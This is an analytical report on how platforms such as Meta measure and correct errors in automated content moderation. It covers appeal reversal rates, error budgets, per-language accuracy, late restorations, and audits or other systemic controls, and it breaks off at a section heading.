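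Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show the same effect. When users appealed removals, the company restored 94% of the posts removed under its cybersecurity rules and only 12% of those removed under its hateful conduct rule. But the restored posts made up about 2.5% of all removals under each rule, because few users appealed cybersecurity removals.

Facebook restored 55% of contested adult nudity posts, or 7.6% of all the posts it removed for adult nudity. For spam, the shares were 27% and 1%. These shares are approximate, because some of the posts contested or restored had been removed in an earlier period.

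Reversal rates leave out mistakes that nobody can appeal. Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, wrote in 2026 that users whose accounts Meta disables often cannot appeal, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). If a platform closed its appeal form to the users it wronged most often, its reversal rate would probably fall.

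The second review also isn't independent of the first. It generally uses the same rulebook and tools, and heise reported that Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions. If those reviewers regularly mistook a reclaimed slur for abuse, the model could learn the same mistake. Appeals would then confirm it, and the reversal rate would stay low despite the errors.

The reversal rate can overstate how often automated decisions are wrong. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, or because the user supplied a document that the software never had. Such a reversal doesn't show that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

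### The least that successful appeals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues, all of whom work at Meta, accept that appeals can't reveal the total number of mistakes, but argue that they can establish a minimum. If a platform reviews the same evidence again under the same rule and restores a post, it has conceded that the removal was wrong. There must therefore be at least as many wrongful removals as reversals of this kind. This minimum is valid even if most wronged authors never appeal, though it will then be far below the true number.

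A platform can compare this minimum with an error budget, the share of wrong decisions it says in advance it will tolerate. In the paper's example, software removes a million posts with an error budget of 3%, which allows 30,000 mistakes. The platform reverses 47,000 of the removals (4.7%) on appeal, so it has exceeded its budget.

It could object that some reversals were themselves mistakes because the posts really did break a rule. But to bring the number of conceded mistakes down to 30,000, it would have to show that 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals were wrong. The budget is therefore broken unless at least 36.2% of the reversals were mistaken. In general,

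break-even share of mistaken reversals = 1 − (error budget × removals ÷ reversals).

The platform can run the test before all the appeals have arrived, and a very bad system will fail it sooner. In the example, reversals pass the limit once about 64% of them have arrived. If 150,000 reversals were on the way, they would pass it once 20% had arrived.

The test depends on several conditions, including that each reversal concerns a different removal from the original million. Dividing July's reversals by July's removals breaks this condition because some of the reversals concern posts the platform removed in June. A bulk restoration after a software bug can also inflate the count if the records don't distinguish it from successful appeals. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when the test appears to show a broken budget, so the platform should check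 them first.

The second reviewer must also see the same evidence and apply the same standard. If a shopkeeper attaches a licence to an appeal, the platform is making a new decision, so restoring the post doesn't concede a mistake. The test also fails if a platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt but uses a stricter standard to measure its precision. Finally, the platform must have set the budget in advance for this group of decisions. One month's shortfall doesn't prove that the platform has missed a long-run goal.

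Even if all the conditions hold, staying within the budget proves very little. With 29,000 reversals, the true number of wrongful removals could be 29,000 or 290,000. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, the test can't detect a problem at all, because reversals can never exceed a 3% budget.

A platform can also pass the test by granting fewer appeals. If it rejected 18,000 of the 47,000 appeals it would otherwise grant, reversals would fall to 2.9% of removals and the platform would appear to be within its budget. The software would have made as many mistakes, and 18,000 more posts would stay down. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say a fall in reversals always needs an explanation and doesn't count as an improvement by itself.

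One remedy is to check the reversals against an audit, in which experts judge a random sample of removals again. Suppose the experts conclude that at most 60,000 of the million removals were wrong. More than 60,000 reversals could then trigger an alarm.

But this alarm wouldn't detect worse moderation. If the software got worse and made 150,000 mistakes, the upper limit from a good audit would also rise, to perhaps 160,000. Genuine reversals still couldn't exceed that limit, because they are only some of the mistakes. The alarm would go off only if the audit or the records were faulty, so it can help find bad measurements but can't show that the software works well.

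User reports can set a minimum for missed violations in the same way. Suppose the platform also leaves up 140,000 posts and later removes them after confirmed reports. Even if all of its million other removals were correct, it caught only 1,000,000 of at least 1,140,000 violations, so its recall can't be higher than 87.7%. The million must include every other removal of violating posts, whichever system or team made it, or the calculated limit will be too low.

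A limit of this kind can be very loose. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 190,252 posts after people complained that it had wrongly rejected their reports. Given its 23.8 million removals, those posts alone show only that its recall was at most about 99%. Facebook reported a recall of 52% for the next half-year. Nobody reports most of what the software misses, so reports provide much less information about recall than a proper sample would.

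The paper is theoretical and reports no data, although its authors work for a company that has the records needed to try the test. Outsiders can't apply the test properly because the DSA requires platforms to disclose the accuracy they achieved but doesn't require them to commit to a target beforehand.

### Are people or machines wrong more often?

Meta claims that its newer models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. This seems to conflict with its employees' complaints to the *Guardian* about wrongful removals and missed nuance, especially in languages other than English.

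Meta's figure and its employees' account could both be true. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) reports one employee's point that automated systems work faster than people and can therefore make mistakes on a greater scale. If Meta's figure means 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes still rises once the software makes over 15% more decisions than people did.

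An average can also hide a decline in accuracy in particular languages. Suppose that 90% of reviewers' mistakes concerned English posts and 10% concerned Tamil posts. If a model made 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in English but 50% more in Tamil, it would make 13% fewer overall. Meta could truthfully publish that figure even though moderation in Tamil had become much worse.

The comparison may omit some mistakes. Meta calculates its published precision from removals, so a post that the software wrongly demotes doesn't lower the figure. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, an insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove and hide harmless posts, and that the company wasn't overseeing the rapid rollout closely enough.

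Meta's more detailed results mostly concern fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Meta says that in early tests its models caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, and no review team had caught any of them. Meta also says AI cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%, though impersonation itself may not have fallen by as much.

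These results are useful, and software may well be better than people at this work, since it can compare a web address or a profile with thousands of others in a moment. But the employees were complaining about nuance, and none of these results concerns satire, political speech or quoted hate speech.

Tonneau and colleagues' results on hate speech and the results on reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose* were less encouraging. But neither study tested Meta's models or compared a model with working moderators, so they can't show whether Meta's reviewers would have done better.

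Meta's overall precision did not get worse in the first months of the change. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Facebook's figure is about the same as in the third quarter of 2025. Instagram's is probably a real improvement, since the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. But these are worldwide averages, and they end five months before the *Guardian* published the employees' complaints.

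Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised by The Decoder, although the company disputes that cost is the reason for the change. The employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs. They may also hear mainly about the decisions that went wrong, since users rarely contact a moderation team about removals they agree with.

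Users may be worse off even if the models do make fewer mistakes. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to one employee, it has become much harder to reach anyone who can help with a nuanced case, even for people who know someone at Meta. If mistakes fell by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but the share that Meta corrects fell from a half to a third, the number left uncorrected would rise from 500 to 580.

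### A comparison that could settle it

A fair test would start with a random sample of posts in each language, including posts nobody had flagged. Ordinary reviewers and the AI system would judge them separately. People who know the language and the rules well would then decide which judgments were right, without knowing who or what had made them. Meta would publish separate figures for wrongful removals and missed violations, for each language and rule.

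The test would have to be fairly large. If people get 10% of removals wrong and the AI gets 8.7% wrong, researchers would need about 8,000 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing those 16,000 posts at three minutes each would take an expert 800 hours per language, which Meta could easily afford. Finding missed violations would take more work because nearly all posts in a random sample are harmless.

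Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using the model. This is a demanding comparison if an independent panel decides who was right. But if the reviewers' own answers count as correct, the model can't score better than they do, and it is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes. Any claim that a model makes fewer mistakes than people therefore depends on who decides what counts as a mistake.

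Even careful estimates can change when reviewers are trained differently or use different methods. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that included nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how people reviewed posts. The company now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence too. If the measuring model misses some of the same violations as the model that removes posts, the statistics will omit them.

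Outsiders can't verify Meta's publications by comparing them with each other. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, point out that platforms write both the transparency reports and the entries in the EU database, so comparing the two tests their consistency, not their accuracy. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators and approved researchers request data from platforms. Tessa and colleagues suggest using it to obtain the original posts and compare them with what platforms reported about them.

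The proposal would use AI to classify the posts because there are so many. This would be a good way to find missing or mislabelled entries in the database, but people would still need to judge whether a disputed joke was hateful. Otherwise, the comparison would only be between one model's classification and another's.

### Errors by language and group

The best-known figure on unequal errors, now several years old, comes from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. York and McSherry recount that, according to these documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted as terrorist were nonviolent, which would make its precision 23%. It can hardly mean that the software deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

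Meta has since replaced much of its software, so the figure doesn't measure how its current models perform. It does show that a company can have a tool this bad in one language while its overall accuracy looks excellent. York and McSherry add that researchers in the region still report excessive removals, and that ways of getting posts restored have "all but collapsed".

For EU languages, Meta has published more recent figures. These are the shares of automated actions on ordinary Facebook content from the first half of 2025 that the company later reversed:

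| Language | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

The rate for each of the 24 languages is higher than the 4.1% that Meta gave for Facebook and Instagram together. The combined figure probably includes the very large number of fake accounts that software closes, whose owners rarely get them back.

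Facebook's published error rate may be four times as high in Italian as in Slovenian because Italian speakers appeal more often, or because Meta has more reviewers who can recognise a mistake in Italian, rather than because the software is worse. A low rate in a small language could also mean that wronged users give up or that the second reviewer misreads the post too. English had a lower rate than 11 of the other languages and a higher rate than 12, so the figures neither confirm nor refute the employees' complaint that the software is worse outside English. They also predate most of Meta's move to language models.

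High reversal rates are more informative than low ones because reversals set a minimum for the error rate. Meta matched these reversals to actions from the same six months, as the test by Agarwal and colleagues requires. If Meta had promised 90% precision for Italian posts, reversing 23.1% of actions would have broken that promise unless about 57% of the reversals were for something other than a genuine mistake. Restoring posts after a bug could account for some of those reversals, but the restoration would have to be very large to account for all of them.

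Other platforms' figures are harder to analyse. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report accuracy by official EU language, but for the second half of 2025 TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported it by country. X covered only seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Figures by country combine Arabic posts from Germany with all other posts from Germany, and figures by official language omit the Arabic posts because Arabic isn't an official EU language.

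Unequal access to appeals makes wrongful removals harder to detect. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their test gives less protection to groups that appeal less, and that it can't show whether moderation is fair. People who fear attention from counterterrorism police, for instance, may not appeal a wrongful removal, which would leave the minimum count of errors for posts like theirs too low to be informative.

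Error rates also differ between groups that share a language. Moderation systems have trouble with slurs that Black communities have reclaimed, for example, but a breakdown of errors by language can't show this because it averages those posts with all other posts in English.

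## What can a successful appeal not put right?

Even when a platform decides an appeal quickly, carefully and correctly, the author can be worse off than if the software had made no mistake, because the platform may restore the post after people have lost interest in seeing it.

### Views that don't come back

Suppose software removes a post 30 minutes after publication, and the post's views have a half-life of two hours. By the decay formula, it has had 16% of the views it would ever have got. How much of the other 84% the author loses depends on when the post returns. If people who would have seen it in the meantime never come back for it, then

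share of views lost = 2^(−s/h) − 2^(−e/h),

where h is the half-life and the platform removes the post s hours after publication and restores it e hours after publication. The table applies this to three half-lives, always with removal after 30 minutes. The last column uses the average time that Appeals Centre Europe takes to decide a dispute.

| Half-life of views | Lost if restored 4 hours after removal | 1 day after | 1 week after | 65 days after |
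|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 63% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 20 hours (estimate for Instagram) | 13% | 56% | 98% | 98% |
| 8.8 days (estimate for YouTube) | 1% | 8% | 42% | 99% |

A half-life of two hours is realistic for Twitter, where Pfeffer and colleagues measured a mean of 131.6 minutes. The median was much lower, because a few long-lasting tweets raise the mean. A tweet restored after a day has lost almost all the audience it still had when it was removed, while a YouTube video restored after the same delay would still reach most of its remaining audience.

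Engagement with Facebook posts also falls quickly, though not as completely as the formula predicts. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) examines public posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The study covered more than 2.6 million posts in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The median post took three hours to get half of its engagement (likes, comments, shares and so on), and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. About a sixth came later, so a post restored after two days might still get some of it if Facebook started recommending the post again. The top 1% of English posts drew 58% of all engagement on English pages, so a wrongful removal usually loses an author little engagement, but occasionally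 a great deal.

Removals in that study prevented only 24% to 30% of the posts' predicted engagement. If wrongful removals came equally late, a wronged author would typically lose about a quarter of the audience. But the study checked English pages only every six hours, so it would have missed many posts that software removed within minutes. Those posts lose the most engagement, and an appeal recovers the least for them.

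### Restrictions that nobody notices

Elvin (2026) reports in *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth* that the writer's Instagram Stories, which used to get at least 10,000 views, were getting about 800. Elvin at first assumed the Stories had become boring, then learned from Meta's AI help tool that Instagram had restricted the account on 30 July for promoting drug use. The offending Story was a joke from 2017 about menthol crystals for blocked sinuses.

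The appeal form offered only explanations that assumed guilt, such as not having known the rule. Elvin picked one anyway and won in about four hours, but had gone almost four months without knowing there was anything to appeal. The drop in views may have had other causes too, since Elvin noticed it only in November.

Users often suspect a demotion because their engagement falls. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey in which 44% of users who believed a platform had secretly restricted them had noticed a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account. Checking from a second account does little to reveal a gradual fall in ranking.

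Ibrahim and Girmay show that view counts can be misleading. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they pooled the 556,946 observations, one side of each argument seemed to get less reach, and the odds of so large a gap arising by chance were below one in 10^140. But repeated readings of the same video aren't independent evidence. When they compared accounts instead of hourly readings, the gap disappeared. The accounts that had looked suppressed were larger, so they had fewer views per follower, and on Israel and Palestine they posted mostly in Arabic.

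This is good evidence against strong suppression of either side among those accounts. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or the demotion of particular videos, which the study wasn't designed to detect. A creator who compares this week's views with last week's has far less data than the researchers had.

Reddit uses shadowbanning extensively, hiding everything a user posts without telling them, but a bot in one of its forums lets users check whether they have been shadowbanned. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) reports 94,173 such checks over a decade, of which only 3.4% came from users who were shadowbanned. If the same proportion held elsewhere and everyone who suspected a demotion complained, about 28 of every 29 complaints would concern a restriction that didn't exist. The figures leave out shadowbanned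 users who never suspected anything.

A clean result from the tools for checking Twitter accounts did not prove that an account was unrestricted. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) warns that Twitter might also restrict accounts in ways that no known tool could detect.

An author can't rely on readers to notice that a post has been hidden. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, which hid posts with a high "toxicity" score from the newsfeeds of 50,000 people. Their views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Compared with 50,000 people whose feeds Nextdoor did not filter, they showed no significant change in how often they visited, what else they read or how much they posted.

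Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about demotions and warning screens, but only if the platform imposed the restriction within the previous six months. A user in the EU who discovered a restriction like Elvin's after seven months would be too late, so the new route is useful mainly to people whose platform has already told them about the demotion.

### Who appeals and who gives up

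Even if reviewers judge every appeal correctly, appeals can widen the gap in wrongful removals between groups. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts by speakers of a widely used language, 100 of them wrongly, and 1,000 by speakers of a small one, 200 of them wrongly. Users appeal half of the wrongful removals in the large language but only a tenth in the small one. Reviewers restore 50 posts in the large language and 20 in the small one, leaving 50 and 180 wrongly removed. The appeals have raised the small language's share of wrongful removals from twice that of the large language to more than three times.

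Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation for real groups, but evidence exists for both parts of it. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed social media users about removals and examined the experiences of conservative, transgender and Black users. A high removal rate doesn't prove a high error rate, because a group can lose more posts by breaking more rules. But moderation systems' trouble with reclaimed slurs shows that some groups do face more mistakes.

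*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had lost posts or accounts. It found significant barriers to recovering accounts, particularly for transgender users and sex workers. Interviews can show what the barriers are, but not how many people they stop.

Some barriers to appeal are deliberate. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a system on Reddit that makes banned users answer a questionnaire as part of their appeal. This discouraged insincere users and those who had posted toxic comments. About 12% of all appeals were toxic, compared with 5% of those that moderators saw under the new system. The researchers concede that people whose first language isn't English may have found the questions harder and given up more often. A platform that looks only at its reduced workload can't tell whether the users who gave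 up were insincere or toxic, or just struggled with the language.

Users also depend on organisations that know the procedure. Appeals Centre Europe gets the most eligible disputes per person from Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia, although its forms aren't available in Slovak. Slovakia's high rate is more likely due to the Slovak association digiQ, which submits disputes in bulk, than to unusually bad Slovak moderation. A campaigning organisation in Belgium also submits disputes in bulk. Germany, the EU's most populous country, ranks only fifth even in total disputes, but Germans also have their own dispute body in Berlin.

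Users who keep contesting an account suspension often don't get a decision based on the content. By March 2026, the Centre had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and only about 1% of them had ended in such a decision.

### Harm outside the case

A successful appeal can restore an account, but it doesn't settle who should cover the losses from the time without it. Santa Monica Daily Press' *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), an opinion piece by the business's owner, describes an automated ban that Meta reversed after 155 days. Customers who went elsewhere during the ban had no reason to return once the account was restored. Elvin had to report the low viewing figures to a paying advertiser and doesn't expect to hear from them again. Suing for compensation under the DSA makes sense only for large losses.

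People may also become more cautious. Even after a successful appeal, Elvin feared another restriction and published a joke about the episode somewhere other than Instagram. Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier study in which people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one of theirs and notified them. Correct removals are meant to have this effect. If mistaken removals have it too, they discourage people from writing lawful posts, and an appeal can't restore posts that were never written. Suchow and colleagues point out that believing a platform is biased can also discourage people from posting. Better moderation wouldn't help those users unless they learned that it had improved.

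Even a completely successful appeal over political speech can come too late to help a candidate in an election. If a candidate brought a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe on the first day of a six-week campaign and it took the average 65 days, the decision would arrive about three weeks after polling day.

Platforms' records give little sign that they take deadlines such as elections into account. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and found no meaningful change in how much or how quickly the eight largest social media platforms moderated. The study doesn't measure wrongful removals, so the number of lawful election posts restored too late is unknown.

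A successful appeal cannot restore evidence of war crimes once every copy is gone. A video of an attack on a village may seem to break the rules on graphic violence, and may also be the only record of who carried out the attack. A host that removes the video as terrorist content in the EU must keep a copy for six months, but an investigation may begin years later. By then the person who uploaded the video may be dead or unable to log in, and so unable to appeal.

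### When the post should have come down

People harmed by a post that wrongly stays up need it removed before it gets most of its views. If the post with the two-hour half-life is an intimate image published without consent, removing it after 30 minutes spares the victim 84% of the views, but removing it after a day spares almost none.

Actual delays are often much longer. In the statements for 2024 that Truong and colleagues examined, the expected delay between posting and removal was 6 days for non-consensual intimate images on TikTok and 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, for privacy violations on YouTube. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook began to remove older posts from US news sources nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when less than 1% of the posts' predicted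 engagement was still to come.

Complaining may not get the post removed. Of the 301 posts that HateAid reported as illegal, 57% had come down after it had used every available remedy short of court. Its internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. YouTube offered no complaint procedure for comments. Half of the 50 cases HateAid took to dispute bodies had no decision after 90 days, and when it won one against TikTok, the company took more than two and a half months to remove the post.

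A successful appeal can restore harmful accounts. EU DisinfoLab (2022) reported that one person ran a network of accounts spreading false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. The platform took down many of the accounts, but the person appealed, got the decisions reversed and carried on for years.

Speed therefore matters a lot to the victim, as the Nextdoor trials illustrate. An earlier version of the filter, which waited for a user to report a comment, cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The later version, which scored posts as soon as people published them, achieved the 95% reduction. The trials differed in other ways, but much of the improvement probably came from acting before anyone had seen the post. When a filter that fast misjudges a post, however, the author loses almost the entire audience, and an appeal can't restore it.

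### What appeals do well

Appeals work best for a user who knows about the decision, can show why it was wrong and has lost something that keeps its value. An account is the clearest example. If the business that Meta banned for 155 days keeps its account for five more years, the ban will have taken up about 8% of the combined period, instead of all of it without the appeal. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reports that venues, publications and community figures also got their accounts back. They can reach their followers again, but because the suspensions were unexplained, they have little idea how to avoid another.

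Personal archives lose little value with time. The woman in TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* compared the loss to a fire, but the company can undo a ban as long as it still has the files. A reference video or an artistic photograph can also find viewers months later. Clearing a strike is worthwhile even if nobody sees the restored post, because the next mistake might otherwise lead to suspension.

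Successful appeals aren't rare. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025. That was 42% of those it received, or 47% excluding duplicates.

One person's appeal can also help people who never appealed. If it leads a platform to delete a mistaken entry from its list of known files, the software stops removing other copies of that file. Dispute bodies can also inform policy by collecting cases. In March 2026, the European Commission and the board of national regulators asked Appeals Centre Europe for evidence to use in a report on systemic risks. The Centre supplied examples from three organisations, including Polish posts in which prominent politicians had amplified hate speech, and ethnic hatred circulating among Balkan communities in the EU. Sports bodies plan similar collections on the abuse of athletes.

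A thousand documented mistakes are more useful to a regulator than a reversal rate that a platform calculated itself. But these collections contain only cases that somebody chose to bring, so they are least informative about unnoticed demotions and people who gave up.

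## What could control automated decisions besides case-by-case review?

Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, and often too late to matter. Some scholars therefore want oversight to focus on the choices a platform makes before its software evaluates any post, such as where to set a threshold or how many reviewers to hire for each language.

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply rules like judges and users need ever more rights of appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre". Suppose the invented platform raises its upper threshold slightly, and its wrongful removals fall from 8,000 a day to 5,000. This one engineering decision spares 3,000 authors a day, including those who would never have appealed, but it also leaves more violations online. Appeals would never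 reveal this trade-off, because each one concerns a single post.

A low error rate does not help someone whose post the platform wrongly removed. A court that convicts the right person 99% of the time still has to hear appeals from the 1% it wrongly convicts. A platform can also lower its overall error rate while treating a minority worse. Appeals are also the only control that users can start themselves, without waiting for a regulator or researcher to act.

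Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* replies to Douek in defense of individual review. Klonick agrees that moderation is a complex system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but objects to treating systemic and individual approaches as alternatives. Individual decisions are part of the system, and Klonick fears that dismissing them would endanger the notice and appeal rights that advocates have won.

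Douek's proposed reforms include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, enforced by a government agency. Klonick expects these to produce theatre too, citing Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation can lead factory workers to hide more of what they do. Klonick also thinks it is dangerous to let an agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" over the least visible part of speech governance. That objection is serious for an agency that decides which posts should stay up, but much weaker for one that only checks whether a company met its own published error rate.

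TikTok would need about 700 reviewers on duty to spend three minutes on every EU complaint, which is expensive but not impractical. This weakens Douek's practical argument, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), that appeals alone would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce".

The EU adopted both approaches in the DSA. While legislators were still negotiating the law, Keller (2022) complained in *The DSA’s Industrial Model for Content Moderation* that it made appeals the main way of improving moderation. But the DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess their risks and undergo an audit every year.

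### Testing before release

A platform can test a classifier separately for each language and topic and set the threshold for automatic removal accordingly. Suppose a threshold of 0.95 gives 98% precision in English but only 85% in Maghrebi Arabic, which needs a threshold of 0.99 to reach 98%. If the platform uses 0.95 for both, a removal in Maghrebi Arabic is more than seven times as likely to be wrong as one in English. Separate thresholds avoid this disparity, but the software then removes fewer Arabic violations, so the platform needs more Arabic-speaking reviewers, which it may not have.

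Tests by topic can show which kinds of posts the software misclassifies. Tonneau and colleagues inspected the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores and found that an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. An engineer who knew this could add examples of ordinary swearing to the training data.

A large company can manage the labelling. Estimating a precision of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 expert-labelled removals. Doing this for ten rules in each of 24 languages takes 180,000 labels, or 9,000 hours at three minutes each, and the company has to repeat much of it for every new model.

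However, a test is unreliable if its labels are wrong. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke the languages. Test results also go out of date as people change how they write, sometimes to evade the filter.

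### Declaring an error budget

Tests are more useful to outsiders if the platform says beforehand what result it will accept. An error limit of 3% on 400,000 removals a day would allow 12,000 wrongful removals a day. The DSA doesn't require such a target, and without one a company can call almost any result satisfactory after seeing it.

Agarwal and colleagues would set the error budget for decisions that share one rule, language, market, model version and period. Otherwise, a platform with an overall error rate of 2% could stay within budget even if a tenth of its removals in one language were wrong. Successful appeals can then show that the platform has exceeded its budget, but they can't show that it has stayed within it.

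A company can still set a generous budget, or meet a strict one by removing very little. It would therefore need a second budget for missed violations, which are much harder to count. Publishing budgets in such detail could also show spammers where detection is weakest.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, reviewers judge a sample of cases without knowing what the software decided. The platform then publishes the error rates, the margins of error and its sampling method. Keller suggests that this might produce fairer outcomes than appeals, which come disproportionately from more privileged people, such as men, and in huge numbers from spammers. Verfassungsblog recommends having a small, well-paid group of experts give detailed feedback on a representative sample instead of glancing at every complaint.

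Agarwal and colleagues describe a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back. Audits of moderation software may do better, because an engineer can change a threshold for every future post at once, while a government board has to change the habits of many officials. But an audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will make the change.

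Auditors can also make the same mistakes as the software. If the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread the same phrase, appeals will fail and the auditors will report high precision. At least some auditors should therefore come from outside the company and know the dialect or community concerned.

### How to spend 10,000 reviews a day

Suppose the invented platform can do 10,000 human reviews a day. Each day, its software removes 400,000 posts, 8,000 of them wrongly, and leaves 547,500 borderline posts for people to check. About 11% of the borderline posts break a rule.

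Users appeal 10,000 of the removals, and 2,400 of these appeals are justified. In one of the platform's 20 languages, it removes 30,000 posts a day, 3,000 of them wrongly, while its error rate in the others is about 1.4%. The 10,000 borderline posts with the highest expected reach would each get another 20,000 views, and the rest would get 200 each. The table assumes that reviewers are always right.

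| Use of the 10,000 reviews | Wrongful removals corrected that day | What it prevents | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2,400 | Further harm to the authors who win | At least 2,400 removals were wrong |
| Random removals, 500 per language | About 180 | Nothing directly, but 1,500 wrongful removals a day if engineers then halve the error rate in the worst language | The approximate error rate in each language |
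| High-reach borderline posts | None | 22 million views of violating posts | How well the classifier judges popular, doubtful posts |

Reviewing appeals helps the most authors immediately. But the platform learns nothing about the other 5,600 wrongful removals, and the 24% reversal rate doesn't show that one language accounts for more than a third of all mistakes.

The random sample would make that language stand out, because reviewers would find about 50 mistakes among its 500 posts, compared with about seven in each of the other languages. They would restore very few posts that day, so almost all the benefit depends on the engineers fixing the problem.

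Reviewing the high-reach posts would prevent about 65% of views of violating borderline posts, although reviewers would see fewer than 2% of the queue. They would also clear about 8,900 innocent posts before the platform restricted them. But this wouldn't help someone who receives a threat that only 20 people see. Tonneau and colleagues partly allowed for this problem in their simulation by using the logarithm of engagement, so that a few viral tweets didn't crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences.

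The platform can split its reviews between sampling and appeals. Sampling has sharply diminishing returns, since 1,000 random removals are enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within 0.9 percentage points, and 10,000 improve this only to 0.3. The platform could sample two languages a day, with 500 reviews for each, and cover all 20 in ten days. If it used the other 9,000 daily reviews for appeals, it would restore 240 fewer posts a day than if it reviewed only appeals. Halving the error rate in the worst language would prevent 1,500 mistakes a day, so some sampling is worthwhile if the engineers act on the results.

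A platform can't calculate the right way to divide the remaining reviews, because it has to weigh the benefit to authors who get their posts back against the benefit to people who are spared harmful posts. A platform in the EU has less freedom to choose, since it has to decide every complaint under human supervision.

### Waiting for a person before severe actions

A platform could require a person to approve the actions that do the most damage, such as closing an established account. A partial precedent comes from 2020, when the pandemic led platforms to rely more on automation. According to York and McSherry, Twitter said it would impose only temporary suspensions during that period, and YouTube said it would issue strikes only where it had "high confidence" in a violation.

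Facebook couldn't do this for every account. Its software terminated 105.4 million EU accounts in the first half of 2025, about 582,000 a day. Reviewing each for three minutes would take 4,850 people on duty, more than Meta's EU workforce could supply. But most of these accounts were probably fake. If 1% were more than a year old or had a real following, about 50 reviewers on duty could check those. Verfassungsblog similarly proposes that people who lose all access to a platform should be able to reach a human representative, except perhaps for spam and duplicate accounts.

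Reviewers may approve whatever the software recommends. Waiting for review also gives a fraudster more time. The platform could limit that harm by blocking new posts and payments, without deleting anything, until someone has reviewed the case.

Notice before suspension gives the user a chance to explain. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required Facebook to do this. The main difficulty is that some people would use the warning to move their victims to another service or destroy evidence. If hackers have seized the account, the warning may also go to them. The platform should then send it to contact details that the owner registered before the takeover, and freeze the account while it waits for a reply.

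### Temporary measures while a case is pending

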